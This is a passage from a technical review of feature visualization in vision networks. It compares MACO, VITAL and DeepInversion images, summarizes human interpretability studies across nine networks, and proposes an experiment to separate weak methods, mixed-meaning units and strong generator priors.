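| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 3.9% | 99.8% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 17.5% | 89.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

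The rows run roughly from the smallest network (about 8 million parameters) to the largest (about 300 million). For MACO, the network's own accuracy rises up to ConvNeXt and then falls, so it shows no consistent trend with size. The two ViT-L networks are almost the same size, but their accuracies differ by 19 points. They differ mainly in patch width, 16 pixels in one and 32 in the other, so architecture seems to matter at least as much as scale.

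A picture made to raise one class score can score higher for another class. In the cross-activation table, an off-diagonal entry is then larger than the diagonal one. MACO raises the chosen score but does not constrain the others, and a pattern that raises the "tabby" score a little can raise the "tiger cat" score more. Görgün and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features in the pictures mislead the network.

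*VITAL* also compares images of five dog breeds in a two-dimensional map of a network's last hidden layer. Real photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made with Olah and colleagues' method all landed on one point, far from any real dog, while *VITAL*'s images fell in the middle of the right clusters. Such maps distort distances, so this only suggests that Olah and colleagues' method failed to keep the five units distinguishable.

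The visualized network and the CLIP model sometimes disagree widely on whether a picture shows its intended class. ConvNeXt classified 66% of its own MACO pictures correctly, while the CLIP model classified 7% correctly. The gap was largest for DeepInversion, a method that makes the statistics of a picture's activations match those of the training data. DenseNet121 classified 100% of its own DeepInversion pictures correctly, while the CLIP model classified 10% correctly. An outside network evidently couldn't use most of what identified those classes to DenseNet121, and a person probably couldn't either.

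*VITAL* scores well with both judges, close to real photographs. But it generates pictures by matching the activations of reference photographs, and for a class output those photographs are randomly selected from the class itself, so the input already contains information about the class. Stable Diffusion has the same advantage when its prompt contains the class name. Neukirch and colleagues generated pictures this way without using a classifier, and classifiers recognized most of them. Identifying class outputs is therefore a poor test for prior dominance, because a strong prior passes easily when it is given information about the class. Hidden units are a better test, provided that the researcher also scores the prompted pictures from before optimization.

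### Human tests across nine networks

People have judged many more units than any generator-based visualization method has covered. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the prediction test of Borowski and colleagues on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two of them were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

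Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret. With natural exemplars, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. Synthetic images made with a method like Olah and colleagues' were less useful than exemplars for every network the researchers tried them on, and they seemed to become less useful as the networks' classification accuracy rose. The researchers made none for the transformers because they found no method they trusted for them.

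A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave significantly more helpful synthetic images than the ordinary version, and only GoogLeNet was in the same range. This fits the evidence that robust classifiers are less prone to adversarial gradients. Diffusion guidance addresses the same problem through the generator, so it should help a robust classifier less. Nobody seems to have tested the combination with human participants.

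Zimmermann and colleagues also made the test harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even with natural exemplars and fell close to chance with synthetic images, because people had learned to recognize little beyond the images that activate a unit most strongly.

The finding probably carries over to identification, although the prediction test never involves a second unit. Researchers could test this by replacing the weakly activating photograph with one that strongly activates a neighbouring unit but not the unit being tested. Someone who has learned "beach" from the sand channel's pictures would then have to choose between sand and gravel. The task, the software and the data from 767 units already exist.

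### Telling three explanations apart

When pictures for different units look alike, or look like nothing in particular, there are three likely causes, each of which leaves a different pattern. The method may be too weak to activate the units, the units may have mixed meanings, or a strong prior may fill the pictures with content that has little to do with the units.

| Cause | Does the network identify its units? | Do people identify them? | Do a unit's natural exemplars share something visible? |
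|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method | no | no | yes |
| Mixed meanings | yes | sometimes | no |
| Strong prior | yes | no | yes |

Real cases will be mixtures. In the first column, a prior that keeps the activation low looks the same as a weak method. Raising β or changing the generator distinguishes the two. A weak method fails with every generator, but if the prior can't produce what the unit responds to, a different generator may succeed.

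MACO's weakness as a method explains its poor results on class outputs well. DenseNet121 identified only 9% of its MACO images but all of its DeepInversion images, so its class outputs are easy to tell apart with a stronger method. The largest CLIP models may have done poorly for the same reason, but there was no second method to compare against.

The evidence for mixed meanings is strongest for hidden units, because the advantage of SAE features shows up with real images and no generator. How common the problem is depends on which units are examined. The OpenAI researchers judged 38 of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP models interpretable, nine responsive to several things that each made sense, and three uninterpretable. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, only 28 of 100 DINOv3 neurons were clear. These numbers aren't in direct conflict, because the neurons come from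 different depths and were judged differently. Humans studied the CLIP neurons with photographs, synthetic images and words, while an AI rater judged the DINOv3 neurons from four pictures each. Even the interpretable CLIP neurons respond to related things. For example, one for "morning" also responds to pictures of breakfast. Its overlap with a breakfast neuron would appear in the cross-activation table as a large off-diagonal entry, which would accurately reflect what the neuron responds to.

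The explanation that a strong prior causes the confusion has the least direct evidence, because neither group that guided a diffusion model scored whole sets of units against each other. If the generator causes people to confuse units, then changing the generator should change which units they confuse. For example, people would mix up the sand and palm units if the generator put palm trees on every beach, but might mix up sand and ploughed fields if it were trained on aerial photographs. Confusions that occur with both generators come from the network.

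One laboratory could run this experiment. Generating eight images for each of 200 hidden units takes about 43 hours on a single H100 at the speed of EnergyDPS, and one pass of those 1,600 images through the classifier gives their entries in the table for all 2,048 units. Repeating the experiment with a second generator doubles the time. The human part needs only the ten-way matching task, with natural exemplars of the nearest units as the wrong answers.
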